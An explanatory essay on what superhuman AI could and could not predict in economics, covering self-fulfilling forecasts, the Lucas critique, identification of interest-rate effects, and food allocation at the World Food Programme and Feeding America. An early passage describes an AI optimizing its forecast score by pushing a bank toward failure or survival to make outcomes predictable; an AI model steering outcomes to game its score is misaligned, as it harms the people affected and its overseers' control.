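People in a bank run do what they expect others to do, whereas drivers try to avoid it. Suppose 5 per cent of a bank's customers will withdraw their money if customers expect 5 per cent to do so, but 90 per cent will withdraw if they expect 90 per cent to, because they fear the bank will run out. A forecaster whom the customers trust could predict either figure and be right, because the prediction would set their expectations.

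Both figures would be equally accurate, but the forecaster's choice between them determines whether the bank survives. An AI asked only for a forecast would in effect be making that decision. Palacio-Vera finds that when everyone in a group copies what they expect the others to do, a public forecast that people believe can come true even if nobody could have predicted the outcome privately.

Rewarding an AI for accuracy could make this worse. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* observes that a forecaster can earn a better score by making the outcome more predictable. In Perdomo's example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. Suppose the event is a bank's failure. A forecast near 50 per cent would be almost exactly right, but its expected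 Brier score, where lower is better, would be about 0.25 because the result would be close to a coin toss. A forecast of 0 would make the chance of failure 1 per cent, and a forecast of 100 per cent would make it 99 per cent. Either forecast would have an expected score of 0.01.

An AI that optimized only for its score would not favor saving the bank over ruining it, and a better model of people would make it better at either. The people responsible for the bank could instead ask the AI what each possible announcement would lead to, then choose which one to make.

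### The Lucas critique

The same problem is central to the Lucas critique, as Perdomo notes. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in past data may disappear once a government bases its policy on it, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. His best-known example concerns inflation and unemployment. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. For years, inflation averages 2 per cent and varies unpredictably around it. Workers and firms expect 2 per cent when they agree on wages.
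2. In some years inflation turns out to be 4 per cent. Firms can charge more for their goods while wages stay as agreed, so they hire more people, and unemployment falls from 5 to 4 per cent.
3. Economists study these years and conclude that two extra points of inflation reduce unemployment by one point.
4. The government decides to keep inflation at 4 per cent permanently, hoping to keep unemployment at 4 per cent.
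5. Workers notice that prices now rise faster every year, and they ask for wages to match. Firms no longer gain from hiring more people.
6. Unemployment returns to 5 per cent, but inflation stays at 4.

The economists had described the past correctly. But unemployment had fallen because inflation was higher than people expected, and a permanent policy of higher inflation could not keep surprising them.

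This is a serious problem for the learned economic simulator that Hassabis hopes for. A system that learned only from the years before the policy could reproduce those years perfectly and still predict 4 per cent unemployment. More data from the same years would not help, because nobody had yet lived under the new policy.

A better model of people could help a great deal. If the simulator represented how workers form expectations, it could predict that they would ask for higher wages. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps did this without AI in the late 1960s, when they argued that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would not last once people came to expect inflation. In the 1970s, many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. But the way people form expectations can change too. Workers who ignored inflation when it was low may follow it closely after a decade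 of rising prices, so the simulator would also have to predict that change.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that one part of the future was impossible to predict. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
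3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step is plausible because predicting a discovery in full means making it. If someone in 1900 had predicted exactly what the theory of relativity would say, they would already have had the theory. Popper extended the claim to machines and held that no predictor, human or mechanical, can scientifically predict its own future results.

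The argument does not rule out every social forecast, as Popper accepted. A bus company can predict how many passengers it will carry on Monday without knowing what physicists will discover. People can also predict that a discovery will happen without knowing what it will be, for example that engineers will find ways to make batteries cheaper.

Popper's argument might not fully apply to a superhuman AI, because the AI could already know what people have yet to find out. A mathematics teacher can often predict what her pupils will discover next because she already knows the subject. But an AI could predict its own future discoveries no better than people can predict theirs. If AI came to do most of the world's research, the discoveries that mattered most for an economic forecast could be the AI's own, which a better model of people would not help predict.

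### Rivals with equally capable AI

An AI that predicts people well gives its owner an advantage over anyone without one. That advantage may disappear when a rival gets an equally good AI.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knows her opponent's habits can win most of the time. But if the opponent's AI tells him to roll a die and play rock on 1 or 2, paper on 3 or 4 and scissors on 5 or 6, she can expect only to break even. Even a perfect model of how he thinks would not help her, because the die determines his choice.

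Financial markets limit prediction in another way. If an AI predicts that a share now worth $100 will be worth $110 tomorrow, the AI's owner can profit by buying today. If many traders have the same AI, they all try to buy, and the price rises towards $110 before most of them can profit. Traders may already be starting to compete in this way. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are among the quickest to buy AI forecasts. A founder of Preseen told the newspaper that AI systems will soon dominate prediction markets. His co-founder had used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on one such market. Gains like this should become rarer as more traders use similar systems.

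Better prediction can sometimes be useful between rivals. Two countries that both want to avoid a war could benefit if each understood what the other would treat as an attack, so they would have good reason to make their intentions easy to predict. A country planning a surprise attack would try to make its intentions hard to predict, and could use its own AI to find out what signs the other side's AI was monitoring.

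### What a better model of people would change

Suppose a central bank had a much better model of how firms set prices and how workers decide what wages to ask for. It could choose an inflation forecast that would still be accurate after everyone had heard it, and it could test a new policy without assuming that people would keep behaving as before. These would be large improvements, and the bank wouldn't need to predict what any particular person would do.

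The model would help less with events that nobody has recorded or that have not happened yet, such as a new technology that halves the cost of energy. It could show that either of two forecasts would come true if the bank published it, but the bank would still have to choose between them. The bank's advantage over currency traders might be brief. Traders with the same model could work out the bank's next move and trade before it acted.

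## The effects of interest rates: finding causes without experiments

To predict what the next rate rise will do, a central bank would like to know what earlier ones did. But central banks change rates in response to the economy, so decades of records of interest rates, output and prices mix the effects of each change with the effects of whatever prompted it. Even a highly intelligent reader may not be able to separate the two from those records alone.

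Nakamura and Steinsson (2017), in *Identification in Macroeconomics*, give the example of 2008. House prices were collapsing, which hurt households, firms and banks. As signs of a severe downturn mounted, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, responded by cutting interest rates sharply, but output still fell. Someone who saw only the rate cuts and the fall in output might wrongly conclude that lower rates shrink the economy.

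The Fed employs hundreds of economists so that each rate decision takes account of the latest news, which means that rates don't change at random. If the Fed could offset every disturbance perfectly, output would never change, and rates would appear to go up and down with no effect.

### Two economies with the same data

A small model makes the problem exact. Let *y* be output and *r* the interest rate, each measured as a distance from its normal level:

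*y* = −*b*·*r* + *u*

*r* = *a*·*y* + *v*

The first equation describes the economy. Each extra point on the interest rate lowers output by *b*, and *u* stands for everything else that affects output, such as house prices or exports. The second equation is the bank's rule. The bank raises the rate by *a* for each extra unit of output, and *v* is the part of the rate that does not respond to output, such as a change in how much inflation the committee will accept. The shocks *u* and *v* are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Economists can see output *y* and the interest rate *r*, but not *u* or *v*.

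Solving the two equations together gives:

*y* = (*u* − *b*·*v*) / (1 + *a*·*b*)

*r* = (*a*·*u* + *v*) / (1 + *a*·*b*)

Now compare two economies. In the first, interest rates have no effect on output. In the second, they have a large one.

| | Economy 1 | Economy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the rate on output (*b*) | 0 | 1 |
| Bank's response to output (*a*) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Variance of *u* | 1 | 3 |
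| Variance of *v* | 0.75 | 1 |
| Output | *u* | (*u* − *v*)/2 |
| Interest rate | 0.5*u* + *v* | (*u* + *v*)/2 |
| Variance of output | 1 | (3 + 1)/4 = 1 |
| Variance of the rate | 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 | (3 + 1)/4 = 1 |
| Covariance of output and the rate | 0.5 | (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 |

The covariance measures how much output and the rate move together. When two quantities are jointly normal and centred on zero, their variances and covariance describe them completely. The two economies therefore produce the same patterns of data, and no reasoner could use records of output and interest rates to tell them apart. A million years of records would only give more precise estimates of the same three numbers. Other economies also fit these numbers, because there are four unknowns and only three measurements. One has *b* = 2, *a* = 1.25 and shock variances of 7 and 1.3125.

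Economists call this a failure of identification, meaning that no amount of the same kind of data could show which of the competing causal explanations is right.

A forecaster could do well in either economy without knowing which one it was, because in both, when the rate is one point above normal, the best guess is that output is half a point above normal. A simulator that learned from these records, as Hassabis proposes, could reproduce them perfectly. But a central bank that compared simulated years with high and low rates would find higher output in the high-rate years, even though raising the rate does nothing to output in Economy 1 and lowers it in Economy 2.

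Finer patterns in the data could in principle distinguish the two economies if the shocks were not normally distributed. A change in the bank's behaviour could also help. Suppose that the bank became more erratic after a known date, so that the variance of *v* doubled and nothing else changed. The variance of output would stay at 1 in Economy 1 but rise to 1.25 in Economy 2. A superhuman AI would be better than people at spotting such clues, but it could use them only if they were in the data.

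### An event that breaks the tie

The most useful clue is an outside event that changes *v* and leaves *u* alone. For example, a committee member might fall ill and be replaced by someone who happens to prefer higher rates. Suppose this raises *v* by 1. In Economy 1, the interest rate rises by 1 and output stays the same. In Economy 2, output falls by 0.5, and the rate rises by only 0.5 because the bank responds to the fall. Dividing the change in output by the change in the rate gives 0 in Economy 1 and −1 in Economy 2, which is −*b* in both cases. The economist can calculate this without knowing how much the event changed *v*.

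The economist does need to know that the event affected only *v*. In Economy 1, an event that raised *v* by 0.75 and lowered *u* by 0.5 would raise the rate by 0.5 and lower output by 0.5, just like the committee member's illness in Economy 2. To tell the two events apart, she has to find out why the bank acted.

Knowing the bank's rule would also work. If she learned from its internal papers that *a* is 1, she could calculate *v* for every quarter by subtracting *y* from *r*, and then see how output changed with *v*.

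### How economists look for such events

The most common method is vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations that predict several economic quantities from recent values of all of them. An economist uses one of the equations to predict the rate the Fed would normally have set, given output, inflation and a few other figures. She treats the gap between that prediction and the actual rate as *v*, and traces how output changed afterwards.

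This works only if those few figures capture everything about the economy that the Fed was responding to. Nakamura and Steinsson think this very unlikely, because the Fed has reacted at various times to stock market crashes, foreign crises and the Y2K computer bug. Their clearest example is the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Six days later, the Fed cut its target rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent because it expected the attacks to harm the economy. The output and inflation figures had not changed yet, so a standard VAR treats the cut as arbitrary. If output is weak in the following months, the VAR attributes the weakness to the cut instead of the attacks.

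Early VARs also seemed to show that raising rates increases inflation. In *Interest rates and inflation part 2* (The Grumpy Economist, 2023), the economist John Cochrane gives the usual explanation that the Fed saw inflation coming but raised rates too little to stop it. Economists mostly got rid of the result by adding commodity prices to the equations. Cochrane points out that they searched a long time for this fix, and that they did so because they did not want the original result.

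Christina and David Romer looked for the Fed's reasons in its records. In 1989 they identified six occasions since the Second World War when the Fed had set out to slow the economy to reduce inflation, and they later added a seventh. Unemployment rose sharply after each one. However, other economists noticed that the dates were close to jumps in the price of oil, which could also have raised unemployment. For example, one of the dates is October 1979, a month after an oil shock. With only seven events, a coincidence like this can lead to the wrong conclusion.

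In 2004 the Romers tried a different approach, using the forecasts that the Fed's staff prepare before its meetings. Suppose some other cause of next year's output also influenced the Fed's decision. The Fed must have known about it, so the staff's forecast should reflect it. The Romers therefore removed the part of each rate change that the forecasts could explain and treated the rest as *v*. Cochrane objects that the Fed always has a reason for what it does, and he can't think of one that has nothing to do with output or inflation. This is a good argument against calling the remainder random, but the Romers only need the weaker condition that it is unrelated to what output would have done anyway.

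A third method uses financial markets. By the time the Fed announces a decision, traders have taken account of all the public news. If the decision surprises them and market interest rates jump within 30 minutes, the announcement is almost certainly the cause. These surprises provide the cleanest evidence of the three methods, and they clearly show that the Fed can change real interest rates (rates after subtracting expected inflation) for several years ahead. But the surprises are small and many other things affect output over the following year, so they provide little evidence about the Fed's effect on output.

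Even a market surprise may affect more than *v*. Nakamura and Steinsson found that when the Fed unexpectedly tightened policy, professional forecasters expected more growth rather than less. The forecasters may have taken the decision as a sign that the Fed knew something good about the economy.

Larger events have effects that are easier to see, but the causes can be harder to identify. The Fed under Paul Volcker fought high inflation with very high interest rates at the start of the 1980s. Output recovered in late 1980 after the Fed cut rates, fell again in 1981 and 1982 while it kept them high, and began to recover when it eased in late 1982. Many economists find this convincing evidence that interest rates affect output, but two oil shocks, temporary controls on credit and tax cuts in those years may also have affected it.

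Economists have the firmest evidence where policy changed suddenly. When the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in February 1973, monthly changes in the real exchange rate between the United States and Germany, which compares what goods cost in the two countries, became more than four times as variable. It is hard to think of anything other than the collapse that could have caused this increase at that moment. Monetary policy therefore affects more than the general level of prices, but how much it affects output and jobs remains uncertain.

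### How far the estimates disagree

Nakamura and Steinsson report that the peak effects on industrial production and unemployment are about six times as large with the Romers' 2004 method as with a standard VAR.

Some of this gap arises because the two methods measure different rate rises. The Romers' shocks led to a much larger rise in real interest rates, so they should have had a larger effect. To allow for this, Nakamura and Steinsson divided the total fall in industrial production over 36 months by the total rise in the real rate. The Romers' figure was then 3.5 and the VAR's 1.4, a gap of 2.5 times. They also tried each set of shocks with three ways of tracing the effects over time, using American data from 1970 to 1996:

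| How the effects are traced | Shocks from a VAR | The Romers' shocks |
|---|---|---|
| With the VAR's equations | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| With a separate regression for each month ahead | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| With the Romers' own equation | 1.3 | 3.5 |

The Romers' shocks give both the largest and the smallest figures in the table. The estimates therefore depend on how economists trace the effects of rate changes through an economy that keeps changing for other reasons, as well as on which rate changes they study.

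More data might not settle how interest rates affect the economy. In *SVAR (Mis-)Identification and the Real Effects of Monetary Policy Shocks*, Wolf (2018) tested several popular methods on unlimited data from a simulated economy whose workings he knew. Their results still conflicted, in the same way as they do on real data.

One method counts any disturbance that raises interest rates and lowers inflation as a rate shock. But a surge in demand can raise rates at the same time as an improvement in supply lowers inflation, and both increase output. The method misclassifies this combination as a rate shock, so its estimates show rate rises increasing output. Other methods assume that a rate rise has no immediate effect on output. They get the direction right but underestimate the early effects. Two newer methods, one of which uses market surprises, produce estimates close to the true effects.

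Wolf concludes from the evidence as a whole that interest rate changes have medium-sized effects on the real economy. He made this progress by reasoning about existing methods, without new data, and a superhuman AI could probably do much more of this work. His conclusion depends on the simulated economy resembling the real one. If actual rate changes differ from other shocks in some way that his models leave out, the methods that worked in the simulation could still fail.

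### How much data a standard model needs

Wolf ran some of his tests on a model of the American economy that Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published in 2007. In this dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, households and firms plan ahead, random shocks upset their plans, and wages and prices gradually adjust. Economists often use it as a starting point for new models.

McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, asked how much data it would take to estimate the model. They first fitted it to seven series of American data, including inflation, wages and hours worked. They then used the fitted model to generate simulated data and tried to recover its 36 estimated parameters from that data alone. They made the test as easy as they could. The model was correct because it had generated the data, its parameters never changed,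 and each search for them started from the correct values.

The forecasts stopped improving once the model had about 100 years of data, when they were still worse than those of a model with the correct parameters. Even after 275 years, some estimates had settled on the wrong values. The model consistently underestimated one parameter, which concerns how people's willingness to work responds to wages, by about 93 per cent. McDonald and Shalizi think reliable estimates would require thousands of years of data from an economy that never changed, and they point out that the real economy changed enormously between 1746 and 2021.

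In a second test, they deliberately mislabelled the real data, for example by giving the model hours worked as if they were inflation. There are 5,039 wrong ways to match the seven labels to the seven series. The model forecast the last 51 quarters better with about 38 per cent of these than with the correct labels by one measure of error, and with about 51 per cent by another.

This is a serious problem for a model that is supposed to represent how an economy works. However, those 51 quarters included the deep recession of 2008 and 2009, and no wrong arrangement fitted the earlier years better than the correct one did. McDonald and Shalizi also say they have tested only one leading model and have not proved that all DSGE models share its faults.

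A central bank may not need to know every parameter. If two sets of parameters imply the same effect for a rate rise, it doesn't matter which set is right. But the bank needs some reason to believe the predicted effect, and this model's forecasting record doesn't provide one. A superhuman AI might make more progress by finding a model with fewer parameters to estimate, but it would need evidence that the simpler model was also closer to the truth.

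### Training a forecaster on simulated history

AI systems usually learn from far more data than economic history contains. Chib, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, dealt with this by generating most of the data themselves. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next quarter of economic data much as a language model predicts the next word:

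1. They fitted a version of the Smets–Wouters model to 50 quarters of American data, from 1947 to 1959.
2. They used it to simulate 10,000 economic histories of 1,000 quarters each, or 10 million quarters in total.
3. They divided the possible values of each variable into ten ranges, so that "inflation in the third range" played the part of a word.
4. They trained the network on a mixture of 90 per cent simulated data and 10 per cent real data, drawing the real data from the 231 quarters between 1960 and 2017.
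5. They tested it on the 31 quarters from late 2017 to mid-2025, which included the pandemic and the inflation that followed.

The network chose the right range for the interest rate in 22 of the 31 quarters, compared with 15 for a VAR. For output growth, the network was right 4 times and the VAR twice, while random guessing would be right about 3 times. For inflation, both were right 6 times. The network did better at assigning probabilities to the ten ranges, where it beat the VAR on five of the seven variables. When Chib and colleagues reversed the mixture to 90 per cent real data, most results got worse because the network overfitted the short historical record.

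Simulated data can therefore help a network forecast, even when the data come from a model with known faults. But 31 quarters is a short test, and predicting next quarter's interest rate is a different task from predicting what a rate rise will do. The simulated quarters also contain no new evidence about cause and effect. A network trained on 10 million quarters simulated from Economy 2 could learn that rate rises reduce output, even if the real economy were Economy 1.

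### More natural experiments and finer data

The most promising use of greater intelligence may be to find events that economists have missed. An AI could read the minutes, staff papers and letters of every central bank in every language and look for interest rate decisions that had little to do with the local economy. For example, a country that fixes its currency to another country's may have to raise its interest rate whenever the other country does, even if its own economy is weak.

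The events must have happened, though, and somebody must have recorded the reasons for them. Searching so widely also risks false discoveries. If an AI tested a million irrelevant events, and each had a one in 20 chance of passing the test by luck, about 50,000 would pass. It could guard against this by checking each finding on data it had not used in the search, but the amount of economic history it could set aside is limited.

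Data on regions and households would also help, because there are far more of them than there are national economies. Such data have already ruled out some theories. When the American government sent out stimulus cheques, it randomly varied when households received them. Nakamura and Steinsson report that households spent about a quarter of the money on everyday goods and services within three months. In the simplest models, households plan perfectly and can borrow freely, so they would spread the money over the rest of their lives and spend almost none of it that soon.

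Comparing households cannot directly reveal the effect of a national rate rise, because the rise affects everyone at once. Suppose that spending falls by 3 per cent in towns with large mortgages and by 1 per cent elsewhere. Economists might compare the two groups to try to remove the effects of everything else, which leaves a difference of 2 percentage points. But that difference would be the same whether the rate rise had caused falls of 2 per cent and zero, or 5 per cent and 3 per cent. To work out the national effect, economists need a theory of the effect that the two groups share. An AI might find a better theory, and it could test more of the theory's predictions if banks and tax offices let it see their records.

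### Setting rates partly at random

A central bank could also create the evidence itself. Suppose Economy 2 is the real one, and the bank tosses a coin at each of its eight meetings a year. If the coin lands heads, the bank sets the rate a quarter point higher than it otherwise would, and if it lands tails, a quarter point lower. Because the coin changes *v* and has no connection with *u*, the results would let the bank distinguish Economy 2 from Economy 1.

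In Economy 2, output would be 0.25 lower on average after heads than after tails. But output also varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of about 1, so after *n* decisions the standard error of the measured difference is about 2/√*n*. Researchers usually want an effect to be at least twice its standard error, which would take 256 decisions, or 32 years.

An AI could speed this up by accounting for more of the other influences on output. If that halved the unexplained variation, the bank would need only 64 decisions, or eight years. In practice, rate changes work slowly, so the effects of successive coin tosses would overlap and be harder to separate. The bank would also have to set rates it believed were slightly wrong, and the public would bear the consequences. If the AI set rates itself and responded to everything it knew, there would be even less accidental variation to learn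 from, which would strengthen the case for a coin toss.

People wouldn't take a rate change decided by coin toss as news about the economy or a promise about future rates, so its effects would be easier to measure but less like those of many real decisions. In The Grumpy Economist, Cochrane makes a related criticism of the whole search for shocks. In the standard account, he writes, the Fed defeated inflation in the early 1980s by convincing people that it had adopted a new rule of responding much more strongly to inflation. Measuring the effects of a brief departure from a bank's usual rule may not show the effects of changing the rule.

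### Predicting a new rule from past surprises

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, propose a way to get from surprises to rules. Economy 2 can illustrate it. Suppose economists have observed two things:

- After a certain boom in demand, output was 3 above normal and the bank set the rate 3 above normal.
- A surprise of one unit in the bank's policy lowers output by 0.5 and raises the rate by 0.5.

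The bank's rule is to raise the rate by one point for each unit of extra output. It wants to know how much output would have risen in the boom if it had raised the rate by two points per unit instead. The economists add two units of surprise to the boom, which lowers the rise in output from 3 to 2 and increases the rise in the rate from 3 to 4. The rate now rises twice as much as output, as the new rule requires, so output would have risen by 2 under that rule. This is the right answer for Economy 2, and the economists reached it without knowing *b* or any other part of the model.

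The real problem is harder because a rule determines future rates as well as today's, and people act on what they expect those rates to be. In principle, economists therefore need to know the effects of a separate kind of surprise for every future period, such as an announcement today about rates two years from now. If they instead kept adding new surprises, the Lucas critique would apply, because people would come to expect them. McKay and Wolf had two kinds of surprise, one from the Romers and one from market reactions, and looked for the mixture that came closest to each new rule. For one type of shock to investment, they could approximate several rules well, but not a rule that held the interest rate fixed.

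The method's two main assumptions are that effects are proportional, so that a surprise twice as large has twice the effect, and that people care only about the path they expect rates to follow, not about why the bank chose it. The second assumption fails if people treat the bank's decisions as news about the economy, and Nakamura and Steinsson's evidence on professional forecasters suggests they sometimes do. Another difficulty is that there are more shocks than observed variables once announcements about future policy count as separate shocks. Fujiwara and Pagan (2024) argue in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression* that economists then cannot recover the effect of each shock from the data.

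The evidence is also lopsided. In *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026) find that nearly all the surprises economists have studied changed interest rates only briefly. Evidence from these brief changes was enough to answer two of the three historical questions they considered. One was whether better policy could have made output steadier after the Second World War, and they concluded that it could have, substantially. The other was what would have happened in the Great Recession if the Fed had been able to cut rates far below zero.

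The evidence on brief rate changes was not enough to answer the third question, what the Fed should have done when inflation rose sharply in 2021. Forecasts at the time implied that inflation would last, so the answer depended on the effects of long-lasting rate changes, which Caravello and colleagues had to estimate with models. In standard models, the Fed could have reduced inflation immediately by promising higher rates later, with little or no loss of output in the short run. In models where firms pay less attention to the distant future when they set prices, the promise would not have worked. Both kinds of model matched the evidence on brief rate changes equally well.

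### Simulated households and firms

Some central banks run agent-based models, and an AI could build much more detailed versions with millions of simulated households and firms. It could check them against known facts, for example by sending the simulated households a stimulus cheque and seeing whether they spent about a quarter of it within three months. Such checks would rule out many bad simulations.

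Caravello and colleagues' results suggest that modeling households in more detail might matter less than one would expect. They compared models with a single typical household to models with many different ones. Once both kinds matched the evidence on brief rate changes, they predicted similar effects of long-lasting changes on output and inflation. The important difference was how firms formed expectations. A simulation could therefore describe every household's mortgage correctly and still lead to the wrong advice about 2021 if it misrepresented firms' expectations.

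To get expectations right, an AI could interview thousands of managers about how they set prices, in more depth than any existing survey, and compare their answers with the prices they later charged. But to learn how firms respond when a central bank promises several years of high rates, it would need cases in which a bank had made such a promise and firms had believed it. If there were too few, it would have to wait for more.

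## How to allocate food: calculation and knowledge of needs

Part of allocating food is calculation, such as finding the cheapest way to meet a known need, which people learned how to do in the 1940s. An aid agency also has to know who needs what, and the people who know may have reasons not to tell the truth.

### The cheapest adequate diet

The economist George Stigler (1945) noticed that experts had recommended many "low-cost" diets but that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out the cheapest one. He looked for the cheapest way for an adult to get enough calories, protein, minerals and vitamins for a year, choosing from 77 foods at American prices.

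A version with two foods and invented numbers shows how to find the answer:

| | One portion of grain | One portion of beans | Needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 cents | 20 cents | |
| Calories | 300 | 300 | 2,100 |
| Protein | 6 g | 18 g | 66 g |

1. Eleven portions of grain provide exactly 66 g of protein. They cost 110 cents and contain 3,300 calories, more than anyone needs.
2. One portion of beans has as much protein as three of grain. Replacing three portions of grain with one of beans therefore keeps the protein the same, saves 10 cents and removes 600 calories.
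3. Two such swaps leave five portions of grain and two of beans, which provide exactly 66 g of protein and 2,100 calories for 90 cents.
4. A third swap would leave too few calories. From here, each extra portion of beans can replace only one portion of grain, which adds 10 cents. The cheapest diet therefore costs 90 cents.

This is a linear programming problem, meaning that cost and nutrients grow in proportion to the amounts of food. In such problems, a best answer always lies at a "corner", like the diet of five and two, which only just meets the requirements. The mathematician George Dantzig devised the simplex method, which starts at one corner and keeps moving to a cheaper neighbouring corner until there isn't one. There are about 160 billion ways to choose nine foods from 77, but the method examines very few of them.

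Stigler had no such method, so he used a clever shortcut to work out by hand a diet of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans that cost $39.93 a year. In the autumn of 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators tested the simplex method on his data, which gave them 9 equations in 77 unknowns. *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) reports that the work took them about 120 person-days and that the exact minimum was $39.69, 24 cents less than Stigler's figure. A superhuman AI given the same data could not find a cheaper diet.

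### Vinegar, bouillon and sorghum

A diet may be the exact answer to a calculation and still be terrible. In the early 1950s, Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer plan his meals. He limited the calories and asked for the diet that would make him feel fullest, measuring fullness by the weight of the food minus its water. The computer recommended 500 gallons of vinegar because his data listed vinegar as containing no water.

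The day after Dantzig removed vinegar, the computer produced a plan with 200 bouillon cubes per day. He tried four of them in a cup of hot water and spat it out. His doctor explained that the nutritional requirements had no upper limit on salt because most people have enough sense not to eat too much. After Dantzig limited the cubes, the plan included two pounds of bran a day, and then two pounds of molasses. His wife put him on a diet she devised herself, and he lost 22 pounds.

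A more intelligent system would probably have avoided these mistakes, since it could know that people don't drink vinegar by the gallon. Other facts about what people will eat are harder to know from a distance, as the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food aid agency, has found. In *The Nutritious Supply Chain*, Peters, Silva and colleagues (2021) describe a WFP model for deciding what to put in a food basket, where to buy it, how to deliver it and whether to give out vouchers instead. Sorghum was the most cost-effective cereal in the model for Nigeria, but they point out that choosing it makes no sense if the families who receive it don't know how to prepare it.

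Making all these decisions together helps. WFP paid $0.36 a kilogram for sorghum and $0.24 for wheat, so a planner who compared only purchase prices would have chosen wheat. But including the other costs of getting the food to people, WFP spent about the same on each.

The largest measured saving that Peters and colleagues report is in Iraq. WFP's monthly parcels there had provided 1,844 calories a day for $13.13 per person per month. In late 2015 its staff ran hundreds of analyses with the model, and the agency adopted a basket with 1,841 calories and the same score for other nutrients, for $11.54. With 800,000 people receiving the parcels, this saved about $1.3 million a month, and more than $25 million over 2016 and 2017. Several of the researchers worked for WFP, but the prices of the two baskets are easy to compare.

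The World Food Programme (WFP) also uses a planning tool called SCOUT to decide where to buy and store food. WFP says the tool saved $6.2 million over 2024 and 2025 and cut the time needed to plan for an emergency from two weeks to one day. More computing power and better methods could produce further savings of this kind.

The model can also show trade-offs. In Yemen, $55 million a month could feed four million people with the existing basket, or five million with a basket that provided 80 per cent of the required calories. Linear programming can find the cheapest version of either plan, but WFP has to choose between them.

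### Potatoes for Idaho

Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to about 200 regional food banks in the United States, knew what it wanted to achieve but lacked the facts it needed to do so. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes this problem and the solution Prendergast helped design.

Until 2005, Feeding America allocated food to food banks through a queue. A food bank's place depended on how much food it had received compared with its "Goal Factor", a measure based mainly on the number of poor people in its area. When a food bank reached the front, Feeding America offered it a truckload, and it had four to six hours to accept or refuse. A refusal counted against its place in the queue just as if it had taken the food.

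Under the queue, a food bank with a 1 per cent higher Goal Factor received on average 1.01 per cent more pounds of food, as Feeding America intended. But Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest, which came from local farms, shops and manufacturers. It repeatedly offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reports that the Idaho director told Prendergast, "I'm sick of potatoes." Feeding America also didn't know how much storage space food banks had. According to Works in Progress' *How market design can feed the poor*, cheese sent to a food bank with a full fridge spoiled.

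Prendergast thinks offering everyone the same food was probably close to the best Feeding America could do with what it knew. He found that it could have designed a somewhat better central system, but not one that came near the results of the later market. A superhuman AI working from the same records would therefore have had little room for improvement unless it also knew what was in the warehouses.

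### Bidding with shares

In 2005 Feeding America replaced the queue with the Choice System, an internal market with its own currency. Many food bank directors distrusted markets. One of them, John Arnold, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The directors on the design committee worried mainly that large food banks would outbid small ones, so the committee adopted rules to prevent this:

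- Feeding America gives each food bank a budget of "shares" in proportion to its Goal Factor. Food banks can't buy shares with real money, so one with rich donors gets no advantage.
- Food banks bid for truckloads in two rounds of auctions each weekday. The bids are sealed, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Small food banks don't need an employee to watch for last-minute bids.
- Bids can be negative, down to −2,000 shares. A food bank that wins a load of fizzy drinks with a bid of −500 receives 500 shares for taking it away.
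- Smaller food banks can borrow shares without interest when they need more for a popular load. At least half of the new shares they receive then go towards the debt.
- Every night, Feeding America returns the day's spent shares to all the food banks in proportion to their Goal Factors. If they have spent 10,000 shares between them, a food bank with 2 per cent of the total Goal Factor receives 200, even if it bought nothing that day.

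Food banks can also save shares, bid jointly for a truckload or sell food they already have. Feeding America adjusts the total number of shares as the food supply grows or shrinks, to keep prices fairly steady and help food banks judge what to bid.

The auctions revealed preferences that Feeding America had not known about. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because local donors had already given food banks plenty of vegetables. Food banks with large supplies from elsewhere tended to buy small amounts of expensive food or save their shares, which left more food for the others. Food banks that relied on cheaper food received 66 per cent more of it than they would have under an equal division, and 10 per cent more of the expensive kinds. Arnold became one of the system's strongest supporters.

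Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that reallocating the food increased its value by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year. Food banks also saved $16 million a year by choosing food that was closer to them. Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds of food, but comparing donations before and after the change can't show how much of the rise was due to the change.

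### A second estimate

Prendergast helped to create the Choice System, so an estimate by someone else is useful. In *Choice by Design*, Altmann analysed 26,617 auctions held between 2014 and 2017. Like Feeding America, he couldn't see what food banks had in stock, but he could see what they won and therefore how much each win added to their stock.

After a food bank won one type of food, its chance of bidding on more of that type fell by 35 per cent and then gradually recovered. A food bank that was slow to bid again was probably getting similar food from local donors. Altmann used patterns like these to estimate how each food bank's stocks changed and how much it would value another load. He then simulated the old queue with the same food banks.

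Under the Choice System, Feeding America distributed about 320 tons of food a day. Altmann estimates that distributing the same food through the old queue would have done as much good as 215 tons under the new system. The gain was therefore equivalent to about 105 tons a day, or 32.7 per cent of the supply. In his simulations, an average of 88 per cent of food banks were better off under the Choice System.

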